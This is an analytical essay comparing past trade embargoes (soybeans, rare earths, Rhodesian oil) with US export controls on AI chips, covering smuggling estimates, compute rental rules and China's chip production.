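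A 1986 study by the USDA Economic Research Service found that the short embargoes of the 1970s had "little lasting effect" on trade, prices and farm income. The study covers only the first thirteen years, before the Cerrado had much to sell, so it cannot settle what happened later, but it does rule out the idea that customers deserted American farmers straight away. Ray judges that Brazil would have expanded without Japan's money, only more slowly, and this seems about right. According to JICA, the ban also encouraged Brazilian farmers to plant by raising soybean prices outside the United States. The anchovy collapse and the Soviet purchases had already caused most of that price rise, but a ban by the seller of 70 percent of the crop would certainly have added to it.

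Nixon's soybean ban was the first of four American embargoes or moratoria on farm exports in seven years, according to farmdoc daily (2018), a University of Illinois publication. The others were a halt to Soviet sales in 1974, a halt to Soviet and Polish sales in 1975, and the grain embargo of 1980. The publication suggests that their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Nobody has measured this, but the reasoning is sound, because a buyer can dismiss one ban as bad luck but has to plan for more after four.

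### China's soybean tariff of 2018

In 2018 the buyer caused the disruption. China put a 25 percent tariff on American soybeans in retaliation for American tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States was still eager to sell, but the tariff gave Chinese importers a strong reason to buy elsewhere, and Brazil was the obvious alternative.

Colussi and colleagues put Brazil's share of the Chinese trade that year at a peak of 82 percent and the American share at 18 percent. Some of the business later returned to the United States, and China now takes about half of American soybean exports, compared with 60 percent before 2018. But total American exports stayed at around 2 billion bushels a year while Brazil's rose from 2.8 billion in 2017 to 3.9 billion in 2024, so Brazilian farmers took nearly all the growth in the market.

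This weakens the modest verdict on 1973 in one respect. When American farmers grew 70 percent of the world's soybeans, a large importer that put a tariff on them would have borne most of the cost itself. By 2018 China could impose one and still feed its animals, because Brazil had enough land planted with soybeans. Whoever deserves the credit for developing the Cerrado, soybean farming there turned a buyer that depended on the United States into one that could threaten it. An exporter that counts only the sales it loses to a new rival will overlook this vulnerability.

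China still depends on foreign soybeans. Imports made up about 84 percent of its supply in 2024, and 67 percent of those imports came from Brazil. It has largely replaced one dominant supplier with another that it presumably considers friendlier.

### Rare earths in 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China claims under the name Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain. Within weeks, Japanese companies that depended on rare earths to make magnets, motors and polished glass reported that they could not get shipments out of China. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) puts the stoppage at nearly two months.

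Beijing never announced a ban, and *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan* casts doubt on whether there was one, partly because China had already cut its rare earth export quota by about 40 percent in July, before the collision. The quota applied to buyers everywhere and stayed in force after shipments to Japan resumed, so it is the more likely cause of the price spike, although panic buying after the collision must have added to it. HumanProgress reports that the price of cerium, a common rare earth used to polish glass, rose from $4.15 a kilogram to $150.55.

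Those prices quickly attracted investment. The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, and the Japanese government put hundreds of millions of dollars into Australian supply, chiefly through Lynas, a mining company that processes its ore in Malaysia. Kristin Vekasi, who studies the politics of Japanese supply chains, notes that Japan had diversified little before 2010. Its later search for other suppliers brought it closer to China's neighbours, which Beijing had not intended.

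Manufacturers also learned to use less dysprosium, a rare earth scarcer than neodymium. Makers of car motors add it to neodymium magnets to keep them strong when hot. Only the magnet's outer surface really needs it, so Japanese firms concentrated it there instead of mixing it throughout, and got similar performance from a smaller amount. This saving requires no mine or foreign partner, and engineers are unlikely to go back to the wasteful method when the price falls.

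The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes (2021), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, treat the episode as close to a best case for a sender, because one country controlled nearly all the supply of an input that its target's industries needed. Even so, they found that companies from mine to factory adjusted in ways that kept the cost to Japan down. They conclude that economists will misjudge the harm of a sanction if they don't look at how the particular market works.

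Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues go further in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, which combines evidence from 2010 with a model of world trade. They find that restricting an input can push foreign manufacturers into enough new technology to leave them better off than before, so the policy backfires on the country that imposed it. This requires foreign firms to have the engineers and time to respond. The finding also applies to manufacturers as a group, so some may still run short of a particular metal.

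### How far Japan's dependence fell

Japanese officials and journalists often say that China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 percent to 60 percent, the figures in Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026). Brookings' *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy* gives 85 percent in 2009 and 58 percent in 2020. But TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Develops Tech to Cut Heavy Rare Earth Use* (2025) shows China's share of rare earth metal imports, excluding compounds, rising again after 2018. A 2025 Wall Street Journal article, also carried by Magzter, cites a figure of about 70 percent for 2024 from JOGMEC, Japan's mineral supply agency.

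| Year | China's share of Japan's imports | What the count covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85% | Rare earths | Brookings |
| 2018 | About 50% | Metals only | TrendForce |
| 2020 | 58% | Rare earths | Brookings |
| 2024 | 63% | Metals only | TrendForce |
| 2024 | About 70% | Rare earths | Magzter |

The rows do not form a single series, but the metals-only figures are comparable, and they rose by 13 points in six years. On either measure, Japan made most of its gains in the first decade and then lost some of them. China dropped its quotas at the start of 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and Chinese supply became cheap again.

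China's share of a country's imports also doesn't show whether the country is importing less in total. Suppose a country that imported 100 tonnes, 85 of them from China, learns to manage with 70 tonnes and buys 58 percent of that from China. It now needs about 41 tonnes from China, less than half as many as before, while China's share has fallen by less than a third. For metals that Japanese firms learned to use more sparingly, dependence may have fallen by more than the percentages suggest.

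The averages understate dependence on China for heavy rare earths, the scarcer group that includes dysprosium. Japan still relied on China for 100 percent of its supply, according to trade ministry figures released in January 2025 and cited by TrendForce. The new supply was mostly neodymium and other light rare earths, and nobody outside China had built much capacity to refine the heavy ones.

That gap mattered in 2026, when Beijing again cut off supplies to Japan during another diplomatic row. According to a TrendForce report from that August, Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium in the first half of the year, down 82 percent from the same months of 2024, and none in January, February, May or June. Imports of yttrium fell by 74 percent even though Japan bought it from twelve countries and regions other than China. *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports* reports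 that Malaysia, an alternative source and home of the Lynas plant, shipped Japan slightly more than one tonne in January, measured by metal content. In July, *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) reported, based on company filings, that the shortage was starting to affect the wider economy.

*How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*, a New York Times article by Davis and Notoya, presents Japan's fifteen years of effort as a model for other countries. But Wall Street Journal reporters concluded that partly reducing dependence still leaves Beijing with plenty of leverage, and their view looks stronger after the first half of 2026. Gholz and Hughes were right that Japan's companies adapted well to a two-month stoppage and a high price, but that is weaker evidence about what happens when a country stops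 selling one metal for half a year.

### What sets the speed

Replacing a supplier takes at least as long as building whatever new capacity is needed. A merchant can redirect a cargo in weeks, and a farmer can switch a field to soybeans in a season, but Brazil needed more than a decade of research and credit to turn savannah into farmland, and Japan has not replaced Chinese dysprosium in fifteen years. Rare earth deposits exist outside China, despite a claim repeated by Adnkronos that some rare earths are found only there. *Japan's deep-sea rare earth breakthrough reshaping supply chains* (Sim, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Japan had brought up mud rich in medium and heavy rare earths from 5,600 metres below the Pacific. The remaining difficulty is lifting the mud in quantity and refining it at an acceptable cost.

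*Do Export Controls Pay Off in the Long Term* (2024), which compares several resource cutoffs, argues that they hurt buyers only in the short term. Its best example is Russian gas. European prices peaked at about 345 euros per megawatt-hour in August 2022 and fell to 73.51 euros by early January 2023, after Norway, Algeria, Qatar and the United States sent more gas and the winter turned out mild. Those sellers already had wells and pipelines or ships. The paper applies the same conclusion to rare earths and other minerals, but a new supplier of these may have to build a refinery first, so a cutoff can hurt buyers for much longer.

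A soybean importer can replace one supplier's crop with much the same product from another, but a country building a factory to match today's best AI chip is trying to match a product that keeps improving. If speed keeps doubling every 1.43 years and the country needs six years to match the current chip, the newest chip will by then be about eighteen times as fast. The factory would still be useful, and the country might aim for a faster chip from the start. But years of delay hurt a chip buyer far more than a soybean importer, which is one reason to expect slow substitution to bring less relief for chips than it did for crops.

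High prices attract private investment, but they tend to fall just as the new capacity opens, and a mine financed at the peak needs years of good prices to repay its investors. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, after rare earth prices had fallen. Lynas nearly did too, and survived largely because its Japanese lenders eased the terms of its loan. A state that wants a second supplier has to be willing to pay to support it while prices are low and supply seems secure, as Japan mostly was for neodymium. Brazil's subsidies did the same for soybeans.

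Whether a buyer will pay depends on how likely it thinks another cutoff is. Let k be the extra cost each year of keeping a second supplier, X the loss that supplier would prevent in a year when the first one stops selling, and h the chance of a stoppage in any one year. The second supplier is worth having when

h × X > k

If alternative supply costs an extra $20 million a year and would prevent a $400 million loss in a stoppage, it is worth buying when the buyer thinks the chance of a stoppage is above 5 percent a year. China has stopped supplies to Japan twice in sixteen years, a rate of about 12 percent a year. The United States interrupted supplies to the Soviet Union three times between 1974 and 1980. A private company will usually buy less of this insurance than the country needs, because it counts only its own losses and not those of its customers.

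The seller's intentions hardly affect the buyer's calculation. Nixon meant no harm to Japan, but the soybean ban still raised h, because a seller that interrupts supply for domestic reasons may do so again. Repeated short bans are a poor way to keep a customer dependent, since the pressure from each one soon ends but the customer then thinks another ban is more likely. The US halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 lasted about three months, as long as the soybean ban.

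## Leakage: resold cargoes, smuggled chips and rented computing power

Leakage occurs when the embargoing country's own goods reach the target despite the ban. Argentina's corn sales to Moscow in 1980 were not leakage, because Argentina was selling its own crop, which the American embargo did not cover. Leakage that year was small, perhaps 3 percent of the cancelled American grain.

The more control a sender has over a good, the less the target country can replace it by buying from rival sellers. Leakage is still possible as long as a middleman can buy the good legally and a customer in the target country will pay extra for it. A sender that controls a chokepoint makes the good scarce in the target country, which raises the price there and makes smuggling more profitable. As the American position in AI chips gets stronger, the controls therefore depend more on stopping leaks.

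With a good like oil, a company can also keep its own product out of the target country and still make sure the country gets supplied. British oil companies did this in southern Africa for years.

### Oil for Rhodesia

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in November 1965 to avoid majority rule. Britain ruled out force and imposed an oil embargo on 17 December. Beira, a port in the Portuguese colony of Mozambique, was the obvious place to apply it, because landlocked Rhodesia's crude oil arrived there by ship and then went by pipeline to the country's only refinery. No oil entered Beira after the embargo began, and the refinery closed. When tankers tried to reach the port in early 1966, the United Nations Security Council authorized Britain to stop them, and the Royal Navy patrolled off Beira from April 1966 to June 1975.

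Rhodesia bought refined oil instead. It came first through South Africa, then through Lourenço Marques, a Mozambican port about 400 miles down the coast from Beira, and later through South Africa again. Thomas Bingham, a lawyer whom the British government asked to investigate, reported in 1978 that Shell and the state-controlled BP had supplied about half of this oil. The Foreign Secretary, David Owen, gave Parliament his account of how this happened and why successive governments had not stopped it (Hansard, 1978).

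The companies relied mainly on a swap. British sanctions law applied to Shell Mozambique because it was registered in Britain, so the French company Total supplied Rhodesia in its place. Shell and BP compensated Total with oil in South Africa. They could then say their oil went to lawful customers, while Rhodesia received as much as before. Owen later wrote, in an article carried by Insider Zim, that the companies told the British government all about the swap in 1968 and that the government took no steps to prosecute.

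The swap lapsed in 1971, and direct supply apparently resumed. The companies' London offices did not find out until 1974, and even then they did not tell the government. In 1976 the South African state oil company took over the sales to Rhodesia's agents. In return, it gave the British companies' subsidiaries more customers in South Africa, under a formula based on their previous sales to Rhodesia. This swap was still running when Bingham finished the report.

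Several things made the trade hard to stop. Much of the oil passing through Lourenço Marques was for South Africa's Transvaal province, Botswana and Swaziland, and no one could tell a Rhodesian barrel from the others. Ministers considered a blockade that would let in only what lawful customers needed, but decided it would be impossible to administer. In any case, South Africa would have replaced any oil the navy stopped, and Britain would not blockade South Africa. The subsidiaries that made the sales were subject to South African law, and the American and French governments would not restrain their own companies.

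Owen told Parliament that withdrawing the British companies would not have seriously restricted Rhodesia's imports. The British government had failed to enforce its own law, so it had every reason to take this view, but there is good evidence for it. In 1970 Esso, another major company, offered to supply the whole Rhodesian market at heavily discounted prices. Rhodesia declined, probably because several suppliers seemed safer than one. The Beira patrol did force Rhodesia to use slower and more expensive routes, much as the shallow Argentine ports slowed Soviet imports in 1980.

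The Esso offer shows the main difference between oil and chips. If Shell had stopped selling, Rhodesia would have bought the same fuel from someone else, whereas a Chinese company that loses its source of smuggled Nvidia chips has no rival supplier offering an equally good chip at a discount. A leaked chip therefore adds more to the target's supply than a leaked barrel did, so stopping the leak is more effective.

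### How chips get past the controls

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro or through a few large distributors. The distributors supply many small resellers around the world, so a server can change hands legally several times before someone ships it to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that American law still applies to the chips after they leave the country, so a foreign reseller that sends controlled chips to China breaks it. But Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for a later resale only if they knew of the reseller's plan or ignored plain warning signs, which the law treats as knowledge. American officials may need a foreign government's help to see the reseller's records.

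Some companies in permitted countries say they will install the chips in their own data centres, but really exist to pass them on to others. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips over mobile networks, notes that the controls apply to sales and include no check on where chips end up. In the cases it describes, investigators reconstructed the chips' routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

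A Chinese company could also rent the chips, which was mostly legal until November 2026. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules, a view BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not buy an Nvidia chip in Shanghai could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia, without falsifying papers or moving the chip across a border.

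### Quantities in court documents

The largest American case so far is a 2026 indictment of three people connected with Super Micro. According to prosecutors, $2.5 billion of servers went to a company that had nowhere to put them, and most then went on to China. The indictment gives a firm figure for only part of this, $510 million of servers in April and May 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the full $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips.

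In October 2026 prosecutors accused the owner of a Californian server business of using false end-user papers to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The servers contained A100 and H100 data-centre chips and Nvidia's top gaming cards. In August 2025 prosecutors had accused two people of shipping Nvidia chips through the same two countries for almost three years.

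Most of these quantities are still allegations. In one case that ended in a plea deal, involving the company Hao Global, 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China.

### Estimates of the total

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. The H100 is as fast as the H200 but has less memory.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would account for about a tenth of the computing power for training models that China acquired that year. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist extrapolated from known cases, multiplying the number of sellers by how many chips each might sell in a year. Selling restricted chips is not illegal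 inside China, so sellers advertise and journalists can count them. The range is so wide mainly because it is much harder to know how many chips each seller sells.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. It first added up the chips reported in indictments and the press as diverted from legal channels in 2024 and 2025, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second approach adapted the CNAS method to estimate the number of chips arriving in China and gave a median of 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate is about a third of China's total computing power.

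Nearly all of the range in Epoch AI's estimate from this approach comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is reported. Its median for that share is about 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the reported chips reached China and made up 80 percent of all smuggled chips, the total would be under 190,000. If they made up 10 percent, the total would be 1.5 million.

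The reported total is also uncertain because about nine-tenths of it comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia listed only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in storage or somewhere else, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating.

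The newsletter ChinaTalk also estimated a total of 452,000 through 2025, projecting forward from the CNAS figure for 2024. The three estimates are close, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because each is based partly on CNAS's work.

The highest estimate comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Comparing this with the other estimates requires converting power into chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 6 megawatts for a data centre with 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.25 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the figure in H100-equivalents would be higher. Smuggling at its 2025 pace would have taken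 Epoch AI's median to about 1.1 million by December 2026, so SemiAnalysis's estimate is higher than Epoch AI's, but not by a wide margin.

Part of the SemiAnalysis evidence is public trade data, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Nanos and colleagues point out that much of this gap comes from how the two record trade. China records where a good was made, and Taiwan records where it shipped the good, so a Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figure. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

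Price is a stronger clue. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server costs. The average jumped in 2026, but Washington also opened legal sales of the H200 that year, so some expensive servers may have had licences. The public data also cover only part of the claimed 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with the usual eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips, which would need a few hundred megawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on the firm's private data, which outsiders cannot check.

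| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Little evidence on how much each seller sells |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Projects forward from the CNAS figure |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light |
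| SemiAnalysis | Through late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given | Depends mostly on private data |

The evidence best supports a total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These figures are too uncertain to justify a more precise estimate.

### Computing power rented abroad

These estimates leave out rented chips, which may give Chinese companies as much computing power as smuggled ones or more. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the rented amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists have reported. The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts chips that cloud companies don't own and chips they have set aside for American AI developers. This leaves what anyone could rent, and King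 thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower figure. King also cites an estimate of about 1 million by ChinaTalk, whose *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines China's computing power as the chips inside the country plus those it can rent.

The estimates are rough because cloud companies know who their customers are but do not publish the totals or, as far as King knows, report them to the US government. Legally rented computing power was therefore at least as hard to measure as smuggled chips.

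### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first American attempt to control the renting of computing power on a large scale. BIS normally writes such rules, but it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. It is an interim final rule, so it applied at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Under its main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than twenty countries, including China, are under such an embargo. Subsidiaries are classified by where their parent company is based, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese.

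"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' score for chips, or about 760 H200s. That is small compared with the separate clusters of 5,000 chips that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats as a concern if a developer trains one model across many of them. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit, so dividing the chips between buildings does not avoid the limit. The law firm advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and how data centres are added together.

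The rule also requires a licence when an owner that bought chips for permitted customers later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, and large Chinese internet companies run many of these systems abroad.

A second provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The reason given is a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted from there (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia if its supplier reports the shipment. The reports are monthly, and countries that tolerate evasion may face penalties including import restrictions (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to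 AI chips in overseas data centres*).

This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over their Asian rivals. There is also a security argument for it, since Washington can question an American company's executives and demand its records much more easily than it can with a new firm in Johor. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so American-owned data centres abroad are still subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers.

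Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments already on their way get 30 days if they meet certain conditions.

### The first weeks

The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told buyers about the halt. It was unclear whether it was temporary. Nvidia seems to have gone further than the rule requires, probably because a mistake would be expensive and it did not yet know which licences the government would grant. Nanos and colleagues report that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have suspended related loans.

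Malaysia has the most to lose. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the capacity already contracted in South-east Asia "may not happen". That is one person's guess, and centres that mainly serve ordinary businesses are less exposed.

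Malaysia has cooperated with Washington so far. Its trade minister said on 18 November that data centres should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A few days later the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia advised data centres not to house or serve them (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Britain never had this kind of help from South Africa, which wanted oil to reach Rhodesia.

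The rule applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. It is also uncertain how strict BIS will be in granting licences. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of older data centres that served Chinese customers "contestable", so some of those claims may end up in court.

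### Why chips are easier to count than grain but harder to stop

In 1980 American grain came from many farms, and once it was in a ship's hold nobody could tell whose it was. AI chips come from very few companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the specialized memory they use. Each chip has a unique serial number and an identifying cryptographic key. A government could therefore know how many chips exist and who first bought each one, which was never possible for wheat or oil.

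But chips are very easy to move. The largest smuggling case on record, the Super Micro case, involved about 80,000 chips. They would fill about 10,000 servers weighing perhaps 1,400 tonnes altogether, less than a tenth of the roughly 18,000 tonnes that an average grain ship carried to the Soviet Union in 1980.

Resale prices also leave plenty of room for losses. Epoch AI lists one batch of servers that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million in China, and another that cost $50 million and sold for $103 million. If a smuggler resells goods at m times what they cost and loses a share d of the shipments, the business breaks even when

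d = 1 − 1/m

The first batch has m at 1.28, so the smuggler could lose 22 percent of shipments and still cover the cost of the goods. For the second, with m at 2.06, the figure is 51 percent. Transport, bribes and the risk of prison reduce these margins, but customs officers would still have to seize a large share of a small, valuable cargo to make the trade unprofitable. Smuggled chips also keep working for years, long after a shipment of grain would have been eaten.

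AI chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, which helps in finding smuggled ones in Malaysia, where officials can list the country's 117 data centres. It does not help in China, because the government has no reason to look for them and a cluster of 5,000 chips needs only about 6 megawatts.

Location checks could help close part of this gap. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method that measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a server in a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow response does not show that the chip is far away, because networks can be slow for many reasons.

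The method would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is building a version, and the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The check works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it doesn't detect diversion in transit. A skilled operator may also be able to distort the timing.

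Inspections can be faked too. According to the Super Micro indictment, the defendants set out dummy servers with copied serial-number labels for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald therefore also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two. If a share m of the chips is missing and the inspectors ask for n of them, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is

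1 − (1 − m)^n

If a tenth of the chips are missing, asking to see 20 at random gives an 88 percent chance of discovering the loss, and if one in a hundred is missing, the chance is 18 percent. Random requests would expose a wholesale operation quickly and a small one rarely, which is reasonable when two cases account for most of the known total. The requests would also need a register of who owns which chip, which BIS does not have. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald expect private auditors and exporters to do much of the checking.

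None of these methods helps with renting. A chip in Johor passes every location check even if a company in Shenzhen is using it. To detect this, someone has to go through the cloud company's records and check how much computing power each customer gets and who owns that customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose such audits, and rate them as new, fairly intrusive and only moderately effective.

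## How much computing power China is missing

The arithmetic that turned 17 million cancelled tonnes of grain into a net shortfall of about 2 million also works for chips, although every figure in it is rougher. It starts from D, the computing power Chinese companies would have bought or rented without American controls, and subtracts what they got anyway:

net shortfall = D − (home production + legal imports + smuggled chips + rented chips + stocks used up)

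The balance is in H100-equivalents, like the smuggling estimates, because chips differ so much in speed that counting them would mislead. ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s, which together were only as fast as 224,000 H100s. Analysts convert a chip by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations it can do each second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. This ignores memory and software. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably the better chip for answering users' questions because it moves data in and out of memory so fast.

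### The balance at the end of 2025

All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Term | Central figure | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted without controls (D) | 4.0 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 15 to 25 percent of world supply |
| Home production | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.10 | ChinaTalk |
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.57 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19 to 1.35 | ChinaTalk |
| Rented chips | 1.03 | 0.60 to 1.80 | ChinaTalk |
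| Stocks used up | 0 | | Already in home production |
| **Net shortfall** | **1.2** | **None to 3.2** | |

Nobody can observe D, the computing power China would have bought without the controls, just as nobody could observe how much grain Moscow would have bought without the embargo. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. At a 20 percent share, China would have bought 4 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. American companies have raised their spending faster than Chinese ones since 2023, so China's share would probably be lower.

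The four sources of supply add up to 2.84 million, which leaves China 1.16 million short, or 29 percent of what it would have had. Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling, 660,000, reduces the shortfall to about 950,000. At the extremes of the ranges, the shortfall is either zero or more than 3 million.

Two checks support the supply-side estimate. ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing power that China's AI services seem to need and again got about 2.8 million, though this involved a good deal of guessing. A reader also pointed ChinaTalk to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials counted 16-bit calculations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China's borders.

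China made up its losses very differently from the Soviet Union. The withheld quantity, D minus legal imports, is about 3.5 million. Home production replaced at most a quarter of it, half the Soviet replacement share, which fits the replacement formula's prediction for a market where other sellers start small. Leakage, in the form of smuggled and rented chips, covered about 42 percent, compared with perhaps 3 percent for the Soviet Union in 1980. American enforcement has so far affected the shortfall more than Chinese factories have. If the November 2026 rule ended all the renting and nothing took its place, the shortfall would nearly double, to 2.2 million.

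Home production probably provides less computing power than the table suggests. On paper, a Huawei Ascend 910C has 77 percent of an H100's speed, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs 60 percent as well. If every Chinese chip fell short of its specifications by the same proportion, home production would be 0.7 million rather than 0.9 million.

### Designing the chip

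In ChinaTalk's count, Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Chinese-made computing power. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon together supply about 18 percent, and half a dozen smaller firms supply the rest. Deng (2026) expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate China's AI servers as Nvidia retreated, in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI found in a study of Huawei's plans that Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many 4-bit calculations a second as the Ascend 950. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring many chips together. Its current system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's equivalent. A system of 8,192 chips was due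 in the last quarter of 2026. Chips at opposite ends of a system that size communicate through shared links that can get congested, so the system's real speed depends heavily on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

Software is a serious weakness. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

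### Printing it

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and China cannot buy them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints the same layer in several passes. This is slow, and each pass can introduce defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead through 2030.

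Defects matter more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are bigger. If defects fall evenly over the wafer at a density of d per square millimetre, the share of good pieces, called the yield, for pieces of area A is roughly

yield = e^(−A × d)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 square millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, an 800 square millimetre piece would have a yield of 12 percent. By the same formula, a 665 square millimetre piece would yield about 18 percent and a 400 square millimetre piece about 35 percent. The higher yield of smaller pieces is probably why Huawei built the 910C from two 665 square millimetre pieces and the 950 from two 400 square millimetre pieces.

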